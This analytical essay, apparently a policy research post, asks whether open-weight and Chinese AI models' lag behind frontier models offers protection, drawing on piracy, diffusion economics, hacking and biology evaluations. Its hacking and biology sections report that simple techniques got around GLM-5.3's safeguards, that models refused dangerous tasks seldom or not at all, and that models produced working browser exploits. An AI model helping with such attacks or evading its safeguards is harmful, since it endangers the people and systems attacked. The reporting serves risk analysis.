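Its effects showed within days. Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). The Business Times reported that data centres in Asia were approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the hourly rental price of one of Nvidia's newer chips had fallen 7% since the end of October. Rental prices move for many reasons, but a fall is what one would expect if Chinese tenants had been important customers.

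*Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot has been looking for computing capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai is less exposed because its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips, is already partly in operation. It had hoped to release GLM-5.5, with about three trillion parameters, in November, but people familiar with the matter now expect it at the end of the year, or in the first quarter of 2027 or later if the new rule hampers the company. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and which the company says matches models three or four times its size.

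In the same week, headlines warned that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the figure next to export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. But the original estimate was about distillation, not chips. The News International attributes it to DeepSeek researchers, who calculated internally in October, a month before the new rule, that losing all access to distillation could increase their lag behind the best American models from roughly three to six months to nine months.

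The newspaper does not say how it learned of the estimate. Its other details about Z.ai match the Reuters story of the same day, so this one may also have come from Reuters's unnamed sources, but that is a guess. It is also not known how the researchers arrived at nine months. They are well placed to judge what DeepSeek gets from American models, but a company that feels squeezed might exaggerate internally to win a larger budget.

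Taken at face value, the estimate implies that distillation puts DeepSeek three to six months ahead of where it would otherwise be, which is about as long as its entire present lag. Anthropic accused DeepSeek of only 150,000 exchanges, so an effect this large suggests that the company has drawn on American models in other ways or from other providers. Reuters had reported on 17 November, in a story Deccan Chronicle ran as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), that the spread of distillation could undercut the chip controls.

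A complete cut-off is unlikely, because every developer of a strong model would have to be equally careful, and rivals could turn to the one with the weakest safeguards. Constantin reports that when OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to copy, Moonshot turned to the latest models from Google and Meta. Safeguards did slow Moonshot down, according to someone familiar with the company, and they were partly responsible for GLM-5.5's delay.

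The longer wait between Moonshot's major models would also add to its average lag. If Moonshot is about two months behind at each release, as it was with Kimi K3.1 Pro, stretching the interval from six months to twelve raises the average lag from five months to eight. This assumes each new model still lands two months behind, which is optimistic for a company with less computing power. It also assumes Moonshot publishes nothing between major models, which overstates the lag, since K3.1 Pro itself came out between them.

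tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capabilities into those that rest on domestic chips, talent and data and those that come from the United States. The second group includes smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage and the help that researchers get from American models. They want to know what would happen if American companies slowed down on purpose to make time for safety work. A follower that mostly copies would slow down too, because it would soon run out of better models to learn from, whereas one that mostly relies on its own resources would catch up. The measured lag is the same in both cases. DeepSeek's researchers estimated what it would cost to lose one of the American sources, and Moonshot's insiders what it would cost to lose another, but nobody has published an estimate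 for losing all of them at once.

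## Pirated software and imitated products

Soviet engineers needed years to copy an IBM mainframe, but anyone can copy a program in minutes. Like someone who downloads a leaked AI model, a software pirate gets the complete product. The pirate usually falls behind only because new versions go to paying customers. So pirated programs are a good test of how much an old copy is worth when copying is easy.

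### Old copies of a hacking tool

Companies pay testers to break into their networks and report how they did it. Many testers use Cobalt Strike, a commercial program that simulates an attacker who is already inside. Its maker, Fortra, vets its customers, but copies have leaked over the years and criminals have cracked them to get around the licence. Bitdefender quotes Greg Sinclair, a security engineer at Google, as saying that cracked copies are "just as powerful as their retail cousins", except that their users can't easily upgrade them.

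In 2022 Google's researchers identified 34 cracked versions of Cobalt Strike, according to Security Affairs. The files they collected ranged from a 2012 release to version 4.7, the newest at the time. Google said cracked copies were typically at least one version behind, SecurityWeek reported.

Being a version behind didn't stop criminals from doing a lot of damage. According to Microsoft, the attackers who hit Ireland's public health service in 2021 used a cracked older version of the software. By the time they demanded a ransom, they had taken over more than 80% of the service's IT system and forced an organisation of over 100,000 people offline. Over two years, criminals used cracked copies to try to infect roughly 1.5 million devices, though many of those attempts presumably failed. The newest version would probably not have made much difference in Ireland, since the old one was enough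 to take over most of the network.

The lag did help defenders in another way. Help Net Security's *Google seeks to make Cobalt Strike useless to attackers* reports that Google published 165 rules that security software can use to recognise parts of Cobalt Strike, and that it aimed them only at older versions. People using the current version were probably paying customers, while those using old versions were quite likely criminals, so defenders could block old versions without getting in the way of most legitimate testers.

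Google's rules work only while criminals use old versions, and Google has to add more rules as new versions replace old ones. The rules presumably also flag testers who are slow to update. The method is also hard to apply to AI. An old copy of Cobalt Strike leaves recognisable files on the victim's machines, but if a criminal uses an old AI model to plan a break-in or write a program for it, the plan or program may not show which model was used.

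By Fortra's count, the number of unauthorised copies seen in use fell by 80% in two years. It is hard to say how much of that fall was due to Google's rules, because Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, through which healthcare organisations share information about threats, had also taken legal and technical action against the criminals and seized more than 200 malicious web domains. Fortra has an interest in good news about its own product, and its count misses any copies that criminals have learned to hide. Some attackers had also already switched to similar tools, such as Brute Ratel, by the time Google published its rules. The number of attacks may therefore have fallen by much less than 80%.

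### A leaked tool that was already out of date

A hacking tool can also go out of date because its targets improve. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. In April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a tool that exploits the flaw and that most experts attribute to the US National Security Agency. In May a self-spreading ransomware program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to get into computers around the world, including some in British hospitals. NotPetya, a more destructive program, also used it in June.

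EternalBlue was therefore, in one sense, already obsolete when it became public. Owners who had installed the free patch had closed the flaw, although NotPetya could still reach patched machines by other means once it was inside a network. The attackers did great damage anyway because so many owners hadn't installed the patch and so didn't benefit from the two-month head start.

This matters for the argument that a leader's better models can defend against a follower's weaker ones. When the 2017 attacks began, defenders already had a free fix that fully protected against the tool, and they only had to install it.

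### Games, where a few weeks are enough

Video game publishers want much less from a lag than hospitals do. Many add a program called Denuvo to their PC games to prevent copying, but crackers often defeat it eventually. William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, studied how the timing of a crack affects revenue. The sample was 86 protected games released on Steam, a large online shop for PC games, between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*. Volckmann estimated sales from the numbers of user reviews and players.

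Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* reports that a crack in the first week after release cost the publisher about 20% of revenue, and a crack after six weeks cost about 5%. According to heise online's *Games*, after twelve weeks the games earned so little that a crack made practically no difference.

The loss fell to a quarter in about six weeks, so it halved roughly every three weeks. If it went on falling at that speed, a crack that arrives *w* weeks after release would cost about

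20% × 2^(−w/3)

of revenue. At twelve weeks this comes to a little over 1%, which agrees with what heise online reports. It is a rough fit to two numbers, but it gives an idea of what each extra week of protection is worth. For a game that would otherwise earn $50 million, holding out for six weeks saves about $7.5 million, and another six weeks save less than $2 million.

The reports disagree about the average loss. Slashdot reports 19%, while heise online gives a mean of 15% and a median of 20% over the first twelve weeks. Comparing cracked games to similar uncracked games is also problematic, because crackers choose their targets and probably prefer popular games. Neither problem does much to weaken the result about timing, which is also what one would expect if most sales come early.

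Volckmann concludes that publishers could remove the protection after twelve weeks with minimal losses, and might gain customers who dislike it. TechSpot likewise describes the protection as a stopgap for the weeks after launch. Pirates who wait get the same game as everyone else, so the delay protects the publisher only because many people who are willing to pay don't want to wait.

### How fast rivals imitate products

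A company that makes physical products has less to fear from exact copies, since a rival has to work out how to make the product. In a 1985 article, the economist Edwin Mansfield used data from 100 American firms to study how fast information reaches competitors. On average, rivals knew about a decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months. They generally knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

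Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes a 1981 paper that examined 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long. For about half of the products, the imitator needed either less than 40% of the innovator's time or more time than the innovator. No imitator had yet appeared for 14 products, so the researchers relied on the innovator's estimates for those.

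Together, the two studies show how much an imitator's lag depends on when it starts. If an innovator takes three years from deciding to develop a product to launching it, an imitator needs about 2.1 years.

- A rival that hears of the project after 15 months and starts at once launches 3.35 years after the innovator began, so it is about four months behind.
- A rival that waits until it knows how the finished product works, a year after launch, is 3.1 years behind.

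Most measured lags in AI are between three and eight months. They look more like the lags of a rival that starts work before the leader's release than those of an equally good imitator that waits for it. On one index, DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model 130 days after its release, which would have been very fast if DeepSeek had not already been working on reasoning models.

Patents did little to slow imitators. Within four years of launch, competitors had imitated 60% of the successful patented products in the sample. The firms estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by 11%. Patents delayed the first imitator by less than a few months for about half of the innovations, but by four years or more for about 15%. They mattered most for drugs, where they raised the cost of imitation by about 30%. Without a patent, a rival could often work out quickly and cheaply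 what was in a new drug and start making it.

About one product in seven cost at least as much to imitate as to develop. In many of those cases the innovator was better at that kind of work and had experience with related products and processes that no patent discloses. The Soviet engineers who copied IBM's computers also lacked such know-how. Lacking it holds rivals back for a time, but Mansfield doesn't say for how long.

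Firms kept launching new products even though they knew others could imitate them for about two thirds of the cost. Mansfield's main explanation is that the firms expected to make enough money even if imitators appeared within a few years. A well-known brand also kept some imitators away.

### Countries that caught up in time but not in use

The lags between countries are much longer, and poverty explains them better than export controls do. They are still useful here because economists have measured them over two centuries, some using the same definition of a lag. In *World Technology Usage Lags*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006) measured how many years earlier the United States had used a technology as much per person as another country did. In 1970, 32 out of 112 countries had no more cars per person than the United States had in 1908, the year Ford sold its first Model T. Some countries'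 use was lower than any level in the American records, so the researchers could give only a minimum lag.

Countries now get new technologies much sooner than they used to. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them on average 45 years after their invention, and that newer technologies spread faster. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) found that levels of use in different countries converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones.

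The owners of the technologies partly caused this. According to Mansfield, about 27% of the technologies that American multinationals transferred to their subsidiaries in other developed countries in the 1960s were less than five years old. In the following decade, about 75% were.

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, distinguish between when a technology arrives in a country and how much the country then uses it. On a plot of a technology's use over time, a late arrival shifts the curve to the right, and light use shifts it down. Both lower current use, but one can tell them apart by the shape of the curve. Growth in use slows quickly in the first years after a technology arrives and then steadies, so a curve that is still bending sharply indicates a recent arrival.

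The table shows their estimates for six of the 25 technologies they studied. Intensity of use is how much the average country uses a technology compared with Western countries, after adjusting for income and when the technology arrived.

| Technology | Invented | Average adoption lag | Intensity of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanised spindles | 1779 | 130 years | 83% |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 years | 75% |
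| Telephone | 1876 | 49 years | 34% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 55% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47% |

Spinning machines took more than a century to reach the average country, which then used them almost as much as the West did. The internet took six years, and the average country used it less than half as much. The trend isn't smooth, and cars did worse than the internet, but Comin and Mestieri found a pattern across all 25 technologies. For each year later a technology was invented, its adoption lag was about 1.1% shorter outside the West and 0.8% shorter in the West, while its intensity of use outside the West, relative to the West, was about 0.5% lower. At these rates, a technology invented a century after another would reach non-Western countries with a lag about 65% shorter, but they would use it about 40% less intensively relative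 to the West.

Adopting technologies late and using them less both make a country poorer. In Comin and Mestieri's model, as in Nelson and Phelps's, a country that adopts everything *D* years late but is otherwise the same as the leader is poorer by a factor of e^(gD), where *g* is the long-run growth rate. At 2% growth a year, the average lag of 42 years makes a country poorer by a factor of 2.3. A country that adopts everything on time but uses each technology at 47% of the Western intensity is poorer by a factor of about three. Comin and Mestieri calculate that the trends in adoption lags and intensity of use together account for 75% of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries from 1820 to 2000. They attribute a significant part of the divergence in the nineteenth century to late adoption, and the divergence in the twentieth century to low use.

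These estimates cover only 65% of the country-technology pairs studied, mostly because the data for the rest began after the early part of the curve. The model also doesn't explain why some countries use a technology less.

Fourth-generation mobile networks are mostly further evidence that technologies now arrive quickly. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), which extended the data to 31 technologies, found that developing countries adopted these networks after an average lag of only two years. It also found that they use the networks 35% more intensively than rich countries do, which may be a reversal for the newest technologies. But this measure counts everyone who lives within range of a network, including people who don't own a phone. For mobile phones themselves, the paper puts the intensity of use in developing countries at about 43% of that in advanced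 economies.

The gap in use matters for AI because policy can target it. In Comin and Mestieri's terms, limits on chips seem to have held down the intensity of China's AI use more than they have delayed the arrival of new models.

### When a lag protected the owner

Games are the clearest case of a short lag that worked, and they suggest a simple way to judge the others. Suppose that the value of being the only one with a product halves every *h* days. When a copy arrives after *L* days, the share of the value still at stake is

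2^(−L/h)

The lag therefore has to be long compared with *h*, and we can infer little from its absolute length. In December 2026 the best open-weight AI model was 93 days behind the public frontier, and the table shows how much difference 93 days make at different speeds.

| Time in which the remaining value halves | Share left after 93 days |
|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 5% |
| 3 months | 49% |
| 6 months | 70% |
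| 2 years | 92% |

A game publisher would be very happy with 93 days before pirated copies appear. The innovators Mansfield studied also had time to profit before imitators arrived, although their products earned money over years rather than weeks.

A hacking tool's value to an attacker is the number of targets on which it still works, so *h* depends on how quickly victims protect themselves. If half of the remaining victims did so every two years, a criminal who got the tool 93 days late would still find 92% of them unprotected. Organisations can be slower than that. Mansfield found that it generally took more than ten years for all the major American firms in coal, steel, railways and brewing to start using important, profitable new techniques. The formula also overstates how well victims are protected, because it assumes that stragglers update as fast as everyone else, whereas some never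 update and a criminal needs only a few of them.

Copiers lagged longer when they could not get everything that made the original useful. Some lacked the know-how behind a product, as with one in seven of the products Mansfield studied, and others could not get enough of the product itself. Software owners had hardly any protection of this kind against piracy. The criminals who cracked Cobalt Strike had the complete program, and losing the updates didn't stop them from using it.

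Cracked copies of Cobalt Strike did become easier to recognise, but only because somebody sorted the old versions from the new. Defenders also need criminals to have no good substitute, which is doubtful when similar tools are available. And the sorting has to be done in time. Cracked copies were already out of date when attackers used one against the Irish health service in 2021, but Google didn't publish its rules for detecting them until a year later.

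## When an older model is enough

The gang that broke into Ireland's health service had an out-of-date tool, but the existence of a better tool did not make the network harder to break into. A trading firm with an out-of-date AI model is worse off. If a rival's model analyzes a company's results a second sooner, the rival buys first, and the price has moved by the time the slower firm acts. The slower firm loses money even if its model is far better than anything that existed two years ago.

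### Contests and thresholds

Trading is a contest, where success depends on beating an opponent who is also improving, while breaking into a network that nobody has changed only requires reaching a fixed level of capability. CAISI's formula for scoring models covers both cases, because the chance of success depends only on the gap between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. For a contest, the rival's ability replaces the task's difficulty. Chess ratings work this way and use the same scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

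If a leader and a follower both gain 50 points a month, a follower with a four-month lag is always 200 points behind. Fifty points a month is slightly slower than the pace implied by CAISI's figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which trailed by 460 points and eight months. The table shows how often each model solves a fixed task and how often the follower would beat the leader head to head.

| Month | Leader solves the task | Follower solves the task | Follower beats the leader |
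|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 24% | 24% |
| 4 | 76% | 50% | 24% |
| 12 | 97% | 91% | 24% |
| 24 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 24% |

The follower reaches a 50% chance of solving the task in month 4, exactly four months after the leader, and nothing the leader does after month 0 changes that date. The follower later becomes nearly certain to solve the task, but it never wins more than a quarter of the contests.

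Defenders can raise the threshold for some tasks, such as breaking into a bank, but not for others, such as growing a known virus. A bank that installs better monitoring makes every break-in harder, and if it runs its defences on a frontier model and keeps updating them, attackers have to keep improving too.

### Hacking since April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it was the first model to complete The Last Ones, the institute's simulated attack on a company network, and it did so in three of ten attempts. It succeeded 73% of the time on the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

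In July the Institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading models at hacking, but warned that they might not repeat the April jump. If they did repeat it with that lag, one would match Mythos Preview between 7 August and 7 November. Three results show how close open-weight models came.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, completed attempts | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 (Kimi K3, July) |
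| The Last Ones, average steps out of 32 | 22 | 17 (Kimi K3, July) |
| ExploitBench, attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine | 57% | 54% (GLM-5.3, August) |

If the threshold is completing the simulated attack at all, open-weight models crossed it on 27 July, when Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, 111 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview. K3 succeeded once in ten attempts and Mythos Preview three times. Luck could explain that difference, since a model that succeeds 30% of the time would succeed at most once in ten attempts about 15% of the time. But K3 completed 17 steps on average, much closer to the 16 completed by Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model in February, than to Mythos Preview's 22. By the time K3's weights were published, the best closed models were completing the attack in six or seven attempts out of ten, UK AISI and CAISI reported.

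Within the predicted period, open-weight models came closer to the April level in building exploits. The ExploitBench scores come from different testers, however. CAISI measured Mythos Preview, while Z.ai reported its own figure for GLM-5.3. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai also scored Mythos 5, which Anthropic released to vetted organisations in June, at 78.0%. So GLM-5.3 was roughly at April's level in August and well short of June's. On the separate skill of finding and confirming flaws, Z.ai scored GLM-5.3 slightly above Mythos 5, at 84.5% to 83.8%.

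In Z.ai's timed test, GLM-5.3 had built 105 of its assigned attacks after two hours and 130 after six, while Mythos 5 had built 181 and 247. Mythos 5 built more attacks in two hours than GLM-5.3 did in six. That difference in speed would matter a great deal to two sides racing to work through the same software, but much less to a criminal who needs one working attack.

Long attacks are still hard for the followers. In October the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but it was behind those of the leading closed models. The Last Ones is easier to attack than a well-run network because it has no defenders and the attacker starts with access.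 The Institute concludes only that a model that completes The Last Ones can attack small, weakly defended systems.

GLM-5.3's safeguards would do little to stop a criminal. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic got around them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts with simple techniques, none of which worked against the safeguarded Claude models they tested. A security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing in June how easily they could get the earlier GLM-5.2 to help them (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). But the AI-written exploits found in real attacks by then were still poor, so ability in tests was well ahead of observed harm.

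### Six versions of Firefox

The most concrete evidence that an older model can be good enough comes from Epoch AI. Mozilla develops its Firefox browser in public, so anyone can read a security fix, which hints at the flaw, before users receive the update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each version came out. The model produced working attacks on all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. A user could have lost files and saved passwords just by visiting a web page.

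Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the team spent more than $100,000 in total, including the cost of running preliminary tests and building a realistic environment. No provider's safeguards stopped the work. The team spent about the same amount on similar attacks on Chrome, which failed. It does not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe from attacks using better prompts or better open-weight models.

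Anthropic had run a similar test on its own models in June. It reported that Mythos Preview turned eight of 18 recent Firefox fixes into working exploits, and that its public models could also build some with their safeguards off. The two tests don't show which model is better, because GLM-5.3 could choose which fix in a release to exploit and only had to steal a file, while Mythos Preview's exploits ran code on the target.

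The attacker's main constraint here is Mozilla's release schedule, and Firefox now ships updates every week. GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours for each attack, and its fastest attempt took 12. Suppose that a fix becomes public at a random moment in the week and that every user installs the next update at once, which favors the defender. An attack that takes 48 hours would then be ready before the update for 71% of fixes (5/7), and one that takes 12 hours for 93%. A much faster model could only raise that from 93% towards 100%, so an attacker has little reason to want a newer one.

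Mozilla could change this threshold by keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, as Ament and colleagues recommend. If that cut the wait to one day, an attack that took 48 hours would always come too late, and the same open-weight model would no longer be good enough unless it could work faster.

### Biology

The ability needed to make a known pathogen does not rise as AI models improve. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make and use biological weapons. In *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?*, Adler (2025), who had led OpenAI's testing for such abilities, describes it as the first model to reach that level. Earlier that year, Anthropic had tested DeepSeek's reasoning model and found that it had few safeguards against requests for help with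 biological weapons, but not yet much ability to provide it.

If open-weight models trail by four to ten months, one should have reached Opus 4's level between September 2025 and March 2026. Later tests fit that estimate. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GPT-5.5 came out eleven months after Opus 4, so GLM-5.2 is probably past the level that worried Anthropic. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks. CAISI found that it answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models, though less often than other Chinese ones.

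Neither result shows that a novice with GLM-5.2 could make a weapon. CAISI measured whether the model answered and how fully, but not whether the answers were right. Anthropic originally said only that it could not rule out effective help, which is weaker than finding that the help works. Adler acknowledges that Anthropic may have been wrong, that few people want to do such harm, and that getting laboratory materials may be the harder part, although Anthropic's tests included that step.

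A lag of a few months offers little protection now, about a year and a half after Opus 4. If the main obstacle is materials and laboratory skill, it also stops someone with the newest model. If the obstacle is knowledge, an open-weight model has probably already removed much of it.

### Military use

Military researchers have been willing to use much older models. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama into ChatBIT, a tool for answering military questions. The researchers did not say how they had measured its performance or whether it had been put to use. Meta called the alleged role of a single outdated model irrelevant, given how much China was investing in AI.

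DeepSeek's models have since become an obvious choice for such work, and using them requires no foreign licence. Reuters reported in October 2025 that researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. This claim is only about speed, and the assessments may still be bad.

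These cases show that army-linked researchers could get the models and thought them worth the effort, but not that the models affected any battle. A research paper or patent can come years before a working system, or never lead to one.

How much the lag matters would also depend on the job. An army that wants to summarise reports, translate intercepted messages or search maintenance records needs a model that does these things reliably, and a good open-weight model can probably do many of them already. But when one side jams the other's drones and the other adjusts to the jamming, a side that is always four months behind may keep losing. Even then, the number of drones and chips on each side may matter more than the lag.

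### Followers that hold back

When the leader's model crosses a capability threshold, that capability becomes available to everyone only if a follower publishes a model that has crossed it too. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights on safety grounds, which Baptista and Chen reported as a first for a Chinese laboratory, but it eventually published them. Moonshot went further and left hacking data out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. On the company's own hacking test, the published model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a version trained with that data.

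The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. A user could make up much of the difference by trying again. If attempts were independent, the published model would succeed within two tries 96% of the time. The real figure is lower because a model fails some tasks every time.

These figures are a doubtful measure of safety. Moonshot wrote and ran the test, and outsiders can't check the higher score without the uncut model. The test also measures only the model as published, but someone with the weights can train it further on the material Moonshot left out. Early benchmark results for the model with the cuts led Ament and colleagues to think that K3.1 Pro might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at attacks like the one on Firefox.

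Moonshot's stated aim was not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). A company that trails the closed models can keep that promise without giving up much. The limit rises as closed models improve, so Moonshot can still release models with any cyber ability that a closed model already has, including the abilities that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. To keep a particular ability out of circulation, a developer would have to set a fixed limit and stay below it regardless of what others released.

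One developer's restraint does little while others publish their models. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on Chinese AI and American national security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with powerful models. A criminal can download whichever is best at hacking, and GLM-5.3 was already available when Moonshot made its cuts.

A government can regulate all of its country's AI developers at once. In October, China proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding software flaws. The draft was still open for comment when AsiaOne reported on it, and it is unclear whether publishing the weights of a general-purpose model would count as an export.

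### A newer model in the defenders' hands

People who think a lag is safe reply that defenders have the newer model, so they can find and fix any vulnerability an older one could exploit.

The reply works best for software flaws, because a program has a limited number of them and a better model should find most of those that a worse one will find later. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla, which had early access to Mythos Preview, fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes the increase to both better models and improved methods of directing them. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving defenders a head start, found more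 than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

In April, Mozilla wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". The attacks on Firefox came about five months later, even though Mozilla had used a better model than the attacker's. Part of the problem was that each published fix gave the attacker a clue. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed in its 27 October release after Epoch reported it.

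Some simple arithmetic shows why a large head start can leave an opening. Suppose that an older model could find *n* usable flaws and that defenders have already fixed each one with probability *c*, independently. The chance that at least one is left is

1 − cⁿ

If defenders have a 95% chance of fixing each of ten flaws, the chance that at least one remains is about 40%. With 50 flaws, they need a 99% chance of fixing each one to keep that risk at about 40%. This calculation assumes that an attacker needs only one flaw. An attack on Firefox needs several in a chain, so fixing one can break the whole attack. That is why Ament and colleagues expect the October repair to make future attacks harder.

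Security fixes also reach some users late. Mozilla can send an update to 200 million people, but a hospital may have to test a change against old equipment first. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told journalists that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. Until the hospital installs the fix, an attacker with an older model can still exploit a flaw that a better model has already helped repair.

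Many defenders don't have the newest model either. Anthropic gives Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations, so a small hospital or a town council is more likely to depend on a supplier or a public model with safeguards, or to have neither. Open-weight models help some defenders. The model-sharing site Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos thinks that is overstated, and the Firefox result supports him, at least for software with a delay between the fix and the update.

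A newer model helps defenders far less in biology than in software. People's immune systems can't be fixed with an update, and a new vaccine still has to be made and delivered. Anthropic says it has made Opus 4 refuse questions about biological weapons, but that safeguard covers only Anthropic's own model. When someone asks a downloaded model the same questions on a private machine, defenders can't use their own models to monitor the conversation.

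## Whether the delay is long enough to prepare

Hospitals, software companies and health agencies can prepare for the attacks that a downloaded model makes easier, even though nobody can make the model refuse a question. They may have more time to prepare than the length of the lag. As Toner describes it, the adaptation buffer starts when developers can clearly foresee a dangerous ability, which may be before any model has it, and ends when the ability is widely available. The lag is only the part of that period after a frontier model has the ability.

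### What lengthens the buffer

Companies and governments can make the buffer end later by keeping the strongest models private and delaying open releases of comparable ones. They can also start it earlier by forecasting better. Toner therefore approves of *uplift trials*, in which AI companies measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons. Toner judges that the buffer for that ability has begun, partly because OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats.

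The jump in AI hacking ability in April 2026 came with less warning. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the public heard of it, and GLM-5.3 took five months to match it at building exploits. Warning the public when staff first had the model would have added those six weeks to the five months, giving people over a quarter more time to prepare without restricting anyone's access. It would also have told competitors what was possible, which gives a company a reason to keep quiet.

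Toner suggests using the delay to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build the newest models' abilities into defensive software, and plan how to recover from a large attack. For biology, the suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA and developing vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. Toner is not an expert in either field and offers these as a sketch. Several of them look like they would take years.

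Faster progress makes preparing harder even if the lag stays the same. If each buffer lasts *B* months and a new dangerous ability appears every *T* months, on average *B/T* buffers run at once. With five-month buffers and one new threat a year, defenders have seven months after each buffer ends before the next threat appears. If a new threat appears every two months, they must prepare for two or three at once, often with the same engineers and officials. Toner warns that a buffer could be too short for even a single threat if overhauling the security of critical infrastructure is extremely difficult.

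### Lasting restriction or resilience

Toner shares most of the premises behind permanent restriction: better models will make catastrophic attacks easier, some people will attempt them, and nobody can reliably stop them today. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want the restriction to be permanent because a single attack could kill thousands or millions. Better defences lower the chance that an attack succeeds, but that may not be enough if even one success is intolerable. Toner replies that the restriction would fail anyway as the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls.

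Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, think that restriction can gain a few months at most. A longer delay would require a government to control open-weight releases and even access to companies' own services. The restrictions would also depend on a single chokepoint, so if somebody found a much cheaper way to train models, they would fail all at once, and a country that had relied on them would have few other defences.

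They would put the effort into *resilience*, the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm from any source. This includes paying outsiders who report software flaws, testing the security of schools and hospitals, and tracking dangerous biological materials. Their main evidence comes from older programs that search software for flaws. For years, these programs have found flaws on a scale no human can match, and although anyone could download them, they became core tools of defence. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the programs don't repair the flaws they find, and repair is now the slow part.

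Kapoor and Narayanan say governments neglect resilience because it needs legislation, money and many agencies working together, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a handful of companies. These obstacles also count against their proposal, since the American government may be no better at building resilience in the next few years than it was in the last few.

In practice the camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that government testing before release could give defenders more time, and Toner favours some delay. Toner also finds that many advocates of "nonproliferation", when pressed, want only to delay open releases by a year or two, prevent theft by China and give defenders a head start. But no single government can now secure a one-year delay, as GLM-5.3 showed.

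The case for restriction is stronger where preparation takes longest. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) suggests that defenders such as Mozilla and the security company Palo Alto Networks may have needed only a few weeks to find and patch flaws. Vaccines, stockpiles and systems for detecting outbreaks take much longer, so a government that starts work on them only once a model has dangerous biological abilities will be late. For biology, then, the warning time before frontier models gain an ability matters more than the delay before others gain it.

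### The odds that defenders finish first

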